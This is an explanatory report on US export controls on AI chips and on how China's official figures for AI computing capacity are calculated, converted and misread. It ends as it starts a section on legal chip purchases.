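# Effects of Chip Export Controls on the Growth of National Computing Capacity

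## What computing capacity is and what the export controls restrict

Export controls are laws that require a firm to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain places. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence and to the machines that make them. In December 2024 it added the specialised memory those chips depend on. China is the main target. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of these rules, cites China's use of advanced computing in weapons design and mass surveillance. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in the US Department of Commerce that administers the controls.

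The US government wants to limit China's computing capacity. A country's computing capacity is the total rate at which the machines it owns or can access could calculate if they all ran at full speed. An idle data centre has as much capacity as a busy one, so a capacity figure doesn't measure how much computing is done. Capacity is also hard to define, and people who disagree about whether the controls work are often adding up different things.

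### FLOPS and precision

Computing capacity is measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number consists of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, and an operation is one addition or multiplication. The capacity of large machines is usually given in petaflops (PFLOPS, 10^15 FLOPS) and that of countries in exaflops (EFLOPS, 10^18 FLOPS).

A number's precision is the number of bits the chip uses to represent it, which determines how many digits it keeps. FP64, with 64 bits, keeps about sixteen decimal digits; FP32 keeps about seven, FP16 about three, and FP8 barely more than one. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers take up far less silicon, and the chip has fewer bits to fetch, so a designer can fit in many more multipliers. A weather model or a simulated nuclear explosion usually needs FP64, because rounding errors build up over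 millions of steps. Neural networks work with much coarser arithmetic, and most AI work runs at 16 bits or fewer.

The H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that began shipping in 2022, has become the standard reference point for comparing computing capacity. Nvidia rates its main version at 67 trillion operations a second at FP64, 989 trillion at FP16 and 1,979 trillion at FP8. Nvidia also advertises an FP8 figure of almost 4,000 trillion, which assumes that half the numbers in one of the inputs are zeros in a regular pattern, so that the chip can skip them. The highest of these figures is about sixty times the lowest, although all of them describe the same chip.

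Even careful analysts can compare computing totals without matching their numerical precision. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS on the gap between American and Chinese computing power, projects that the big American AI labs had 2.21 million H100s at the end of 2024. At 4 PFLOPS per chip, that gives 8,840 EFLOPS, roughly thirty times China's national target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025. But 4 PFLOPS is the chip's FP8 rate with zero-skipping, and the paper gives no precision for the Chinese target. The same chips provide about 2,190 EFLOPS at FP16 without zero-skipping, or seven times the target, and about 150 EFLOPS at FP64, or half of it. The ratio is unusable until the precision behind the Chinese target is known.

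All of these are also peak rates, which assume that data always reach the chip on time. The research group Epoch AI explains in its comparison of Huawei and Nvidia that the arithmetic units in large training runs spend part of their time waiting for data, and that they wait more as more chips work together.

### What an AI chip is made of, and who makes it

"Chip" can mean a die, which is a single piece of processed silicon, or the finished package, which holds several dies. In a leading AI chip, the logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of ordinary memory dies joined vertically, sit beside it. The logic die and the stacks are mounted on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with very dense copper wiring, which carries data between them through thousands of parallel connections. Engineers use this design because a modern logic die can multiply numbers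 much faster than conventional memory can deliver them.

Current equipment cannot print a logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres. To get more computing power, designers therefore put several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, uses two logic dies in its Ascend 910C, so two million good dies are enough for at most one million of these chips. If it is unclear whether a production estimate is in dies or chips, the estimate can be misread by a factor of two.

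Hardly any firm does all of this work itself. Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip plant, so TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, builds the circuits on silicon wafers by photolithography, etching and deposition. The trade rules call such a foundry a "front-end fabricator". The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* distinguishes it from the outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) that package and test the dies. HBM comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. Toolmakers supply all of these manufacturers, including ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States. China has its own firms at each stage, including SMIC, its main foundry, and CXMT, its largest memory maker.

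The US Bureau of Industry and Security can forbid a sale from Taiwan to China under foreign direct product rules, which extend US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. Nearly all chips are made this way, and the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) presumes that any integrated circuit has passed through at least one relevant American tool.

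### Total processing performance and the H100-equivalent

To write a legal limit, officials needed one number for chips that run at different precisions. They settled on total processing performance, or TPP, and gave the formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the number of bits in the operation. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition (A × B + C), which the industry counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the rate on the manufacturer's data sheet. The rule uses the highest rate the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, excluding any speedup from skipping zeros.

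For the H100, this gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at FP8 and 989 × 16 = 15,824 at FP16, a difference due to rounding. Multiplying by the number of bits is meant to keep a chip's score from rising just because it uses shorter numbers. At FP64 the result is 67 × 64 = 4,288. The rule uses the highest result, so the H100's TPP is 15,832.

A chip's value in H100-equivalents (H100e) is its TPP divided by the H100's. The Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, peaks at 1 PFLOPS at FP8 and 2 PFLOPS at FP4. Either figure gives a TPP of 8,000, or about half an H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of about one to four. In H100-equivalents, however, the estimates are 880,000 and 23 million, a ratio of about one to twenty-six.

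The unit measures only a chip's arithmetic performance, and its most serious omission is probably memory bandwidth. When a language model answers a question, it first reads the prompt, a stage called prefill, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte moved. It then writes the answer piece by piece, a stage called decode. For each piece, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again, so speed depends mostly on bandwidth. The better-equipped version of the Ascend 950 has half the arithmetic performance of an H100 and about the same bandwidth, so in decode it should perform much closer to a whole H100 than to half of one.

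Networking can also favour Huawei, whose CloudMatrix system links 384 chips at high speed, against 72 in Nvidia's comparable rack. But Epoch AI considers Huawei's programming tools far less mature than Nvidia's, and expects the chips to deliver less in practice than their H100e figure implies. The errors in H100e figures are tolerable for comparing national totals, where the gaps are large. They are worst for the chips that Nvidia cut down specially for China, which are a large part of what China has bought.

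### What adds up to a country's capacity

A country's stock of computing capacity is what it has on a given date, and its additions are what it gains in a year. The CSIS estimate of roughly 4.6 million AI chips in China at the end of 2025 is a stock, while Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026 is an addition. Export controls mostly affect additions, but official announcements mostly report stocks, so the announcements can be a poor guide to whether the controls are having an effect. If a country has 1 million H100e, adds 600,000 a year and retires 100,000, its stock grows by 50 percent. If a control halves the additions, the stock still grows by 20 percent, and officials can accurately report a record stock.

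With every term in the same unit, the stock a country can draw on is:

accessible capacity = chips bought legally + chips smuggled in + chips made at home + capacity rented abroad − chips retired

The chip terms accumulate from year to year, but rented capacity lasts only until the contract ends. Rented capacity is also included in the host country's total, so adding up national figures counts it twice. Few published estimates include every term. The CSIS figure consists of 2.69 million Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market and 1.9 million chips from Huawei. It omits smuggled chips, because they are hard to count, and capacity rented from foreign clouds.

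The boundary between the terms is also blurred. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean makers. Most counts classify that chip as domestic production. A control on foundries or memory can therefore reduce the "made at home" term without restricting any Chinese factory.

### The rules from October 2022 to April 2025

| Date | What the rule restricts | Main limits | Term it acts on |
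|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | AI chips for China; chipmaking tools; any controlled item for plants making advanced chips | Bits × trillion operations per second of 4,800 or more, together with 600 GB/s or more of data transfer to other chips | Bought legally; made at home |
| October 2023 (chip rule in force 17 November) | More chips, more destinations, more tools | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 with a performance density of 5.92; a lower tier beneath that | Bought legally; smuggled; made at home |
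| 2 December 2024 (memory limits binding from 31 December) | HBM sold separately; 24 types of tool and three of software; 140 more listed entities | Memory bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre | Made at home |
| 16 January 2025 (binding from 31 January) | Advanced logic dies from foundries | Foundry must presume a chip is over the limit unless an approved or authorised party vouches for it | Made at home; smuggled |
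| 9 April 2025 | Nvidia's H20 | Licence requirement by letter, covering chips that match its memory or interconnect bandwidth | Bought legally |

The 2022 limit restricted a chip only if it exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia made versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, that kept their arithmetic speed but had links slowed to below 600 GB/s. Chinese firms bought 790,000 of them, by CSIS's count. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the interconnect condition, which the research centre CSET notes Nvidia had designed around. Both chips exceeded the remaining arithmetic limit, so the controls now covered them.

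The same rule introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could replace one forbidden chip with several small ones, each with a TPP under 4,800. The lower tier covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send chips in this tier to China if they notified the Bureau of Industry and Security and it raised no objection within 25 days. The bureau had also seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, so it extended the licence requirement to many more countries and to firms headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

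Controls on chipmaking tools and memory act more slowly, by limiting what China can make. The 2022 rule covers plants that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or finer, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. A companion rule added more tools in October 2023. By late 2024, officials had found that Chinese plants were still buying equipment made outside the United States that contained American technology. The December 2024 rule claims authority over such equipment, with exemptions for suppliers in certain allied countries and in countries with equivalent controls of their own. *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the December package covers 24 types of equipment and adds 140 names to the Entity List, the register of organisations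 to which exporters need special permission to sell.

The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the memory limit in that package. It explained that Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM, and that cutting off the supply would slow China's attempts to build its own. However, the limit applies only to HBM sold as a separate part. Once a packager has joined the memory to a logic die whose main job is processing, the TPP rules apply instead. An exporter could therefore ship memory to China inside a permitted Nvidia chip, but could not ship the same stacks separately to Huawei.

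The foundry rule addresses customers who lie about what their chips will do. A foundry relies on the design and the customer's word, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why these may not reveal a restricted chip. Contracts may bar the foundry from studying the design file, and a third party may later combine dies that each seem acceptable into a package that exceeds the limit. An earlier warning sign, 50 billion transistors together with HBM, missed chips that exceeded the limit with fewer transistors. A foundry must now treat an advanced logic chip as restricted unless the government trusts the designer or packager, or the foundry can meet other set conditions. The first lists of trusted companies named 33 designers and 24 packaging and test companies. The TSMC dies in Huawei's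 910C show that the problem was real and large enough to affect China's total computing capacity.

None of the rules in the table forbids a Chinese company from renting time on a restricted chip in someone else's data centre abroad. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security expressed concern about this practice and asked cloud providers to comment on possible further rules, including a requirement to check who their customers are. The controls also have a small effect on how soon chips are retired, which estimates usually ignore. The bureau allowed repairs and software updates for chips that had reached China lawfully, except those in supercomputers. Owners of smuggled chips have no such right, so their machines will probably wear out sooner.

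### Why the H20 was legal and the H100 was not

After the 2023 rule Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, from the same silicon as the H100.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate at FP16 (trillion per second) | 989 | 148 |
| Peak rate at FP8 (trillion per second) | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Logic die area (mm²) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 |
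| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.0 |

The H100 is clearly restricted because its TPP is more than three times the upper limit. The H20's TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, far below the upper limit of 4,800 and just 32 short of the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins. Because its TPP is above 1,600, the lower tier would still apply if its performance density were 3.2 or more. Dividing 2,368 by the die area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, so the H20 needed neither notice nor a licence. If Nvidia had achieved the same TPP on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, it would have had to notify the bureau of its exports.

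Measured by TPP, an H20 equals 0.15 of an H100. CSIS's estimate of China's stock includes a projected 1.9 million H20s and related B20s, more than 40 percent of all the chips it counts. If all of these were H20s, they would equal about 284,000 H100e. But the H20 has more and faster memory than the H100, which the rules kept out of China, and it at least matches the H100 in the decode stage of a language model. The conversion therefore badly understates what China gained for running models, though it is about right for training them.

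The government later took a similar view. Nvidia told investors that officials had informed it on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. TPP includes neither quantity, and the published thresholds did not change. The 2022 rule allowed the bureau to impose such a requirement on a single firm by private notice if it saw a risk that goods would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and Nvidia said officials had cited this risk. In 2026 the government also allowed sales of the H200, a better Nvidia chip that had previously been barred, which has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 and even faster memory.

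## How China sets and reports its official capacity figures and targets

China's target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025 covered every data centre in the country, including those full of ordinary servers. CSIS compared this target with the H100s of American labs. The current target, 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, covers only machines built for AI and is measured at a lower numerical precision. Between the two plans, the government changed how it reports AI capacity, and the published figure rose from 90 to 748 EFLOPS in three months. These figures have to be adjusted for that change before they can be used to estimate the effect of the export controls.

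### Who sets the targets and who counts

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) sets China's capacity targets in its plans, and its officials announce the latest total at press conferences, lately once a quarter. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the newest total as 2,592 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing capacity," the government's term for capacity built for AI, at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year. The ministry was still using that figure in late November, according to Yicai's *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%* (2026).

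The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, publishes studies that partly explain how the figures are calculated. The National Data Administration reports national capacity once a year and also runs a survey of data resources. *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*, its report on that survey, drew on 14,400 valid responses from every sector of the economy. Its total for 2024, 280 EFLOPS, matches MIIT's. Two independent counts would be unlikely to match exactly, so the agencies probably share a source.

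The main private estimate comes from the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur. They put intelligent capacity at 725.3 EFLOPS in 2024, up 74.1 percent, as reported by the journalist Gu. Inspur sells more AI servers in China than any other company, so it has an interest in forecasts of fast growth. The IDC figure isn't a fully independent check on the official studies, because CAICT takes its server shipment data partly from IDC.

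### Two counts of the same machines

CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书（2023年）* (2023), a white paper on computing capacity, estimates the national total from equipment sales:

capacity = sum over the last six years of (servers shipped that year × average performance of a server that year)

CAICT applies this formula separately to ordinary servers and to AI servers. It then adds supercomputers, using the TOP500 list, a similar Chinese ranking, and manufacturers' data. For an ordinary server, performance is the number of processors × cores per processor × clock speed × FP32 operations per clock cycle. CAICT rates AI servers at FP16 and supercomputers at FP64, and converts both to FP32 before calculating the total.

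The white paper gives no factor for converting FP16 performance to FP32. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, performs 312 trillion operations a second at FP16 and 19.5 trillion on its ordinary FP32 circuits. Nvidia also offers a shortened format called TF32 as a substitute for FP32 in AI work, and at TF32 the chip reaches 156 trillion. Converting an A100's FP16 figure to FP32 therefore means dividing by 16, or by 2 if the analyst counts TF32 as FP32.

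The method leaves out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, for which CAICT lacks consistent data. It counts every server for six years, even if the owner scraps it sooner. It also excludes capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, because those servers were not shipped to China. Smuggled chips count only if the market researchers recorded the servers containing them.

CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025), a later edition, applies the method to the end of 2023. It counts six years of shipments, which came to 21.9 million ordinary servers and 1.14 million AI servers. The ordinary servers contributed 140.4 EFLOPS, the AI servers 289.4 and supercomputers 5.1, for a total of 435. AI servers made up about 5 percent of the servers but provided two thirds of the capacity.

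However, MIIT reported 230 EFLOPS for the same date. CAICT prints both figures and labels both as FP32. MIIT's figure is for "infrastructure", which CAICT's annex defines as the capacity of data centres plus that of intelligent computing centres. So MIIT counts the capacity of facilities in use, while CAICT counts that of equipment sold. The two figures have differed since at least 2021, the year covered by CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022).

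| End of year | Facilities in use, from MIIT (EFLOPS) | Six years of shipments, from CAICT (EFLOPS) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 140 | 202 | 1.4 |
| 2022 | 180 | 302 | 1.7 |
| 2023 | 230 | 435 | 1.9 |

Much of the difference is probably equipment outside the facilities that the ministry counts, such as servers in company machine rooms and university laboratories. Early scrapping would explain some of the rest. The two series also show different growth: in 2023 the ministry's total rose by 28 percent and CAICT's by 44 percent. Comparing one year from one series with the next year from the other can show a large rise or fall that did not occur.

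The ministry's announcements don't explain how it arrives at the figure for a single data centre. In 2023 it asked large data centres to join a national computing platform and promised better data collection. Zhou and Tang (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, quote a ministry official, Xie Cun, on an automated monitoring system built on that platform. If more facilities have connected to the platform over the years, some of the reported growth reflects wider reporting rather than new capacity. CAICT's January 2025 edition dropped data-centre capacity from the index that ranks provinces, citing concerns about the availability and representativeness of the data.

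### The target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025

MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which five other bodies including the central bank also signed, set targets for total capacity of 220 EFLOPS in 2023, 260 in 2024 and 300 in 2025. The share of intelligent (AI) capacity was to rise from 25 percent to 30 and then 35 percent, which implies 105 EFLOPS of AI capacity in 2025.

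The plan does not specify a precision, but its glossary suggests FP32. It equates 1 EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, each of which has a theoretical peak of about 0.1 EFLOPS at FP64 and twice that at FP32, so five of them make 1 EFLOPS only at FP32. CAICT later labeled the 2023 total as FP32, and the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) does the same for the 280 EFLOPS of 2024.

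At FP32, the precision of the Chinese target, the H100's ordinary circuits deliver 67 trillion operations a second. The American labs' H100s therefore total about 148 EFLOPS, which is half the target, not thirty times it as in the CSIS comparison. This comparison is still poor, because only the Chinese total includes ordinary servers, of which there are millions. A better comparison is between the labs' 2,190 EFLOPS at FP16 and the 748 EFLOPS of AI capacity that China reported in March 2025. On that basis, a handful of American companies have about three times the AI capacity reported for all of China.

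The plan's targets were easy to meet. When the ministry published it in October 2023, less than three months remained in the first of its three years. Total capacity reached 230 EFLOPS that year, 10 above the target, and 280 EFLOPS in 2024, 20 above the target. Reaching the 2025 target of 300 EFLOPS then required only 7 percent growth, compared with 22 percent in 2024. The plan also called for 50 intelligent computing centres by 2025. CAICT reported that there were already 60 by the end of 2023, using the term for sites with more than 500 AI chips.

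### From 90 to 748 EFLOPS in three months

Of the 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, 90 were intelligent capacity, according to MIIT figures that the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) repeats. The ministry reported 748 EFLOPS of intelligent capacity for the end of March 2025, and Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025) gives 788 for the end of June.

If the first of these increases had been real, China would have installed 658 EFLOPS in one quarter and 40 in the next. At FP16, 658 EFLOPS is the output of about 665,000 H100s or 4.4 million H20s. CSIS estimates that China had about 4.6 million AI chips in total at the end of 2025. If the figures were at FP32, adding that much in the quarter would have taken nearly ten million H100s.

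IDC and Inspur's estimate supports the same conclusion. They put intelligent capacity at 725 EFLOPS for 2024, while the ministry reported 90 EFLOPS for that year, so roughly 700 EFLOPS on the new measure was already running before the jump. The new measure is FP16. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) labels the June 2025 figure of 788 EFLOPS as FP16, and the March figure is so close to it that it must be FP16 too.

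It is less clear whether the switch from FP32 to FP16 explains the whole 8.3-fold jump from 90 to 748 EFLOPS. The switch would multiply an A100's rated capacity by 2 or 16, depending on the conversion, so a mixed stock of chips could well average 8. But CAICT's shipment count had put AI servers at 289 EFLOPS in FP32 at the end of 2023, three times the 90 EFLOPS the ministry reported a year later, nominally also in FP32. Either CAICT and the ministry converted differently, or the ministry's old count missed most of the country's AI servers. In the second case, the ministry may have widened its coverage in early 2025 as well as changing the precision. Both explanations rule out an eightfold expansion, but the published figures are not enough to tell which is correct.

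Several reports have since mixed the two series. Official English-language coverage of the March 2025 figure described 748 EFLOPS as 35 percent of national capacity. That would make the total 2,137 EFLOPS and leave 1,389 for ordinary servers and supercomputers, which had stood at 190 three months earlier. The 35 percent comes from the old series, where it was the target share for 2025. Adding the 748 to the 190 gives an intelligent share of 80 percent. CAICT's November 2025 report gives almost the same share, 80.8 percent, for the eight government-designated computing hubs, so some Chinese reporting already adds FP16 and FP32 figures together.

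*China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (Henan Provincial Government, 2025) is a milder case. It prints the 788 EFLOPS figure near a growth rate of about 30 percent a year for total capacity, a rate that fits the old FP32 totals. The Academy of Engineering's article still gave 90 EFLOPS in October 2025. A reader who compared that with the year-end figure of 1,590 EFLOPS might conclude that China's AI capacity grew almost eighteenfold in 2025.

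### The series since the change

*报告指出：我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026) reports the National Data Administration's year-end figure as 1.59 million PFLOPS at FP16. *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026) gives the figure for the following March. The table collects the announcements. The value for September 2025 is calculated from the growth rate the ministry gave a year later. The last column divides each FP16 figure by the H100's 989 trillion operations a second.

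| End of | Intelligent capacity (EFLOPS) | Added in the quarter | Agency | Stated precision | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 90 | – | MIIT | FP32 (label on the national total) | – |
| March 2025 | 748 | not comparable | MIIT | none; FP16 by inference | 0.76 |
| June 2025 | 788 | 40 | MIIT | FP16 | 0.80 |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | 266 | derived from MIIT | none | 1.07 |
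| December 2025 | 1,590 | 536 | National Data Administration | FP16 | 1.61 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 | MIIT | none | 1.90 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 | MIIT | FP16 | 2.21 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 | MIIT | none | 2.62 |

China apparently added 536 EFLOPS in the last quarter of 2025, about twice as much as in the quarter before or the quarter after. Operators may have rushed to finish projects by the end of the year, or the count may have widened again. The number of server racks in use rose 27 percent in six months, from 10.85 million in June 2025 to 13.73 million in December, after rising 34 percent over the previous eighteen months. The June figure was for racks in "computing centres" (算力中心) and the December figure was for racks in "computing facilities" (算力设施), which sounds broader. This is weak evidence of a wider count, but it is a reason not to rely on growth rates that span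 the end of 2025.

One of those is the ministry's headline growth rate of 177 percent for the year to June 2026. If the last quarter of 2025 had added only as much capacity as the quarters before and after it, the rate would have been about 145 percent. China's AI capacity would still have more than doubled in a year when the United States restricted both chips and chipmaking tools.

The American restriction on the H20 in April 2025 is unlikely to explain the 40 EFLOPS figure for the second quarter of that year, because chips take months to get from a port into a working cluster. Comparing the official totals with independent counts of chips belongs with the estimates of how far the controls have slowed China.

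### The target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030

In September 2026 MIIT published its five-year plan for the information and communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划*. Its table of main indicators lists intelligent computing capacity of 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025 and a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030. The plan does not specify the numerical precision, but the National Data Administration labels the same 2025 figure FP16, so the 2030 target in the same row must also be in FP16.

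At the H100's FP16 rate without zero-skipping, the conversion is:

9,800 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 9.9 million H100e

This assumes that Chinese operators report the same kind of rate. If they report the higher rates that manufacturers advertise for zero-skipping, the target falls to about 5 million H100e. Without that reduction, meeting the target would take about 20 million of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100e, more than twice the total stock that China plans to have in 2030.

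Growing from 1,590 to 9,800 EFLOPS in five years requires 44 percent growth a year, since (9,800 ÷ 1,590)^(1/5) ≈ 1.44. That looks like a sharp slowdown from a recent rate of 177 percent. China's capacity had already grown part of the way by the end of September 2026, and it needs to grow only 37 percent a year from then to reach 9,800 EFLOPS. If it kept growing at the 146 percent recorded for the year to September, it would pass that level in the spring of 2028.

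Percentages are misleading here, however, because the stock is now so much larger. China added about 1,540 EFLOPS in the year to September 2026. To reach the target, it must add 7,208 more in four and a quarter years, or about 1,700 a year. Annual additions therefore need to rise by only a tenth and then stay level, so China could meet the target even if its supply of new chips hardly grew for four years.

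It is unclear whether the ministry expects this outcome. Chinese plans often mark an indicator as binding or merely expected, but this one is unmarked, so its status has to be guessed from other evidence. The planners may have extended a customary growth rate. The plan's 44 percent is close to the 45 percent a year that CAICT forecast in January 2025 for total capacity over the next three years, and to the 46.2 percent a year that IDC (2025) forecast for intelligent capacity from 2023 to 2028. IDC's forecast for 2025 was too low, at 1,037 EFLOPS against an official figure of 1,590. IDC also forecast 2,782 EFLOPS for 2028, which the official series will probably pass by the end of 2026.

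Alternatively, the target may be a minimum that officials are confident of exceeding, as the targets in the 2023 plan were throughout. The new plan's budget also looks cautious. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) highlights the planned 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure, but the plan's table gives 3.7 trillion for the previous five years. The figure covers telecom operators and the larger internet companies, and it includes mobile networks and fibre. A sixfold rise in AI capacity on a nearly flat budget means that the ministry expects much cheaper computing, a large shift of money away from networks, or substantial spending that the indicator doesn't capture.

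The third reading is that the target forecasts chip supply under export controls. About 1,700 EFLOPS a year is 1.7 million H100e, roughly twice Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026, so China could reach the target without imports if domestic production doubled and stayed at that level. The plan also calls for operators to put more effort into adapting their systems to domestic chips. But it doesn't divide the 9,800 EFLOPS between domestic and foreign chips, and officials who simply wanted a safe number would have chosen something similar. The target therefore provides almost no evidence of what Chinese factories can make. Of the three readings, the target as a floor has the best support, because it rests on how the same ministry set its last targets.

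### "6,000 times" the TOP500

The ministry announced a figure of 1,882 EFLOPS in April 2026. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, an article from the South China Morning Post, compared this figure with China's entries in the TOP500 list of supercomputers. A ratio of 6,000 implies that those entries total about 0.3 EFLOPS. The article suggested that China has a "dark pool" of computing power far larger than public reports show.

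Most of the ratio comes from the units. The TOP500 ranks machines by their measured speed on an FP64 benchmark, whereas the ministry adds up rated speeds at FP16. The article acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable, and puts the Chinese total at 120 to 230 EFLOPS after adjustment. That amounts to dividing by 8 to 16, which is reasonable for an H100, whose FP16 rate is about 15 times its FP64 rate, but far too small a divisor for the chips that China bought in bulk. Nvidia's H20 can perform only about 1 trillion FP64 operations a second, against 148 trillion at FP16. A stock of 1,882 EFLOPS made up entirely of H20s would provide less than 13 EFLOPS at FP64.

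The rest of the gap comes from a difference in coverage. The TOP500 lists single machines whose owners choose to submit a result, and Chinese institutions have stopped submitting their best ones. The ministry's figure covers data centres across the country, most of which no one would enter in a supercomputer ranking. A total for AI data centres is not evidence that China has powerful undisclosed supercomputers, though it may well have them.

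### What the official total leaves out

The ministry publishes one total for chips of every origin, so smuggled H100s, H20s that Nvidia sold legally and Huawei Ascends are all counted together if operators report them. This is the most damaging omission for judging export controls, because a rise of 400 EFLOPS could mean that restricted chips are getting past the controls or that Chinese factories are replacing the missing imports. Shipment data give some idea of the mix. CAICT's November 2025 report cites IDC figures of more than 2.7 million AI accelerators sold in China in 2024, of which over 820,000 were Chinese, and puts the domestic share at 30 percent, up from 15 percent the year before. But these figures count chips, so they give little indication of how the EFLOPS are divided.

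The announcements also do not give the age of the machines or the rate at which operators retire them. An A100 from 2021 counts at its full rated speed for as long as it stays in use. Nor do they specify whether the rated speed includes zero-skipping, and including it could by itself double the figure for recent Nvidia chips.

The only national figure the ministry gives for how much of this capacity is used is the rack occupancy rate (上架率), the share of data-centre rack space that holds equipment. It was a little over 55 percent in 2021, 58 percent in 2022 and close to 60 percent in 2023, and had reached 71.4 percent by June 2026. Under the 2023 plan, officials were to look harder at new projects in regions where the rate was below 50 percent, so the government clearly knew that such regions existed.

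The 29 percent of racks that are empty contain no chips, so they are not idle AI capacity and add nothing to the 2,185 EFLOPS reported for the same month. A full rack may also hold servers that nobody has rented. Rack occupancy shows whether developers put up too many buildings, but the announcements don't give a national utilization rate for the chips.

CAICT works for the ministry, but its November 2025 report is critical of how the chips are used. CAICT found that the load on AI data centres varies widely and falls short particularly at those built by local governments and state investment companies. It describes a tendency to focus on construction and neglect operation, although it thinks this is changing. Its chosen success stories include a centre in Ningbo that has kept more than 80 percent of its capacity in use since it opened in January 2023, and one in the small city of Lichuan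 that passed 80 percent within three months. A less impressive example is a city platform in Wuxi, which pools 3,555 PFLOPS from 20 centres, equivalent to about 3,600 H100s, and had served 17 companies.

Even a busy chip runs well below its rated speed. CAICT's industry survey found that clusters training large models typically achieve less than 40 to 50 percent of their theoretical rate, and that operators consider a result in that range rather good. American clusters have a similar shortfall, so it affects comparisons between countries much less than idle centres do.

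Scattered capacity is a problem more specific to China. CAICT estimates that training a leading model takes a cluster of 10,000 or more high-end chips, while many local centres have around 100 PFLOPS, equivalent to about a hundred H100s. Such a centre can adapt an existing model or run one for local users, but even a thousand separate centres of this size would not give a company a place to train a frontier system. The number of large sites is growing. The National Data Administration counted 42 clusters of 10,000 chips at the end of 2025, and TechNode reported 52 facilities above that size in September 2026. Chinese operators are also trying to join distant sites together. China Unicom has trained a model across 300 kilometres and, according to CAICT, achieved more than 95 percent of the efficiency of a single cluster. If that works routinely, the national total will become a better guide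 to what China can train.

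## Foreign chips: bought, smuggled and rented

China's official total combines imported and domestic chips, and it leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. To find out what the controls let through, analysts have to estimate legal purchases, smuggling and foreign rentals separately. They use company accounts for legal sales, court cases and unusual trade statistics for smuggling, and mostly tender documents and press reports for rented capacity. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that China had legally bought about 460,000 H100e, smuggled in 452,000 and gained access to just over a million abroad.

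### Legal purchases up to April 2025

ChinaTalk's count of legal purchases covers six chips, with the figures rounded here.

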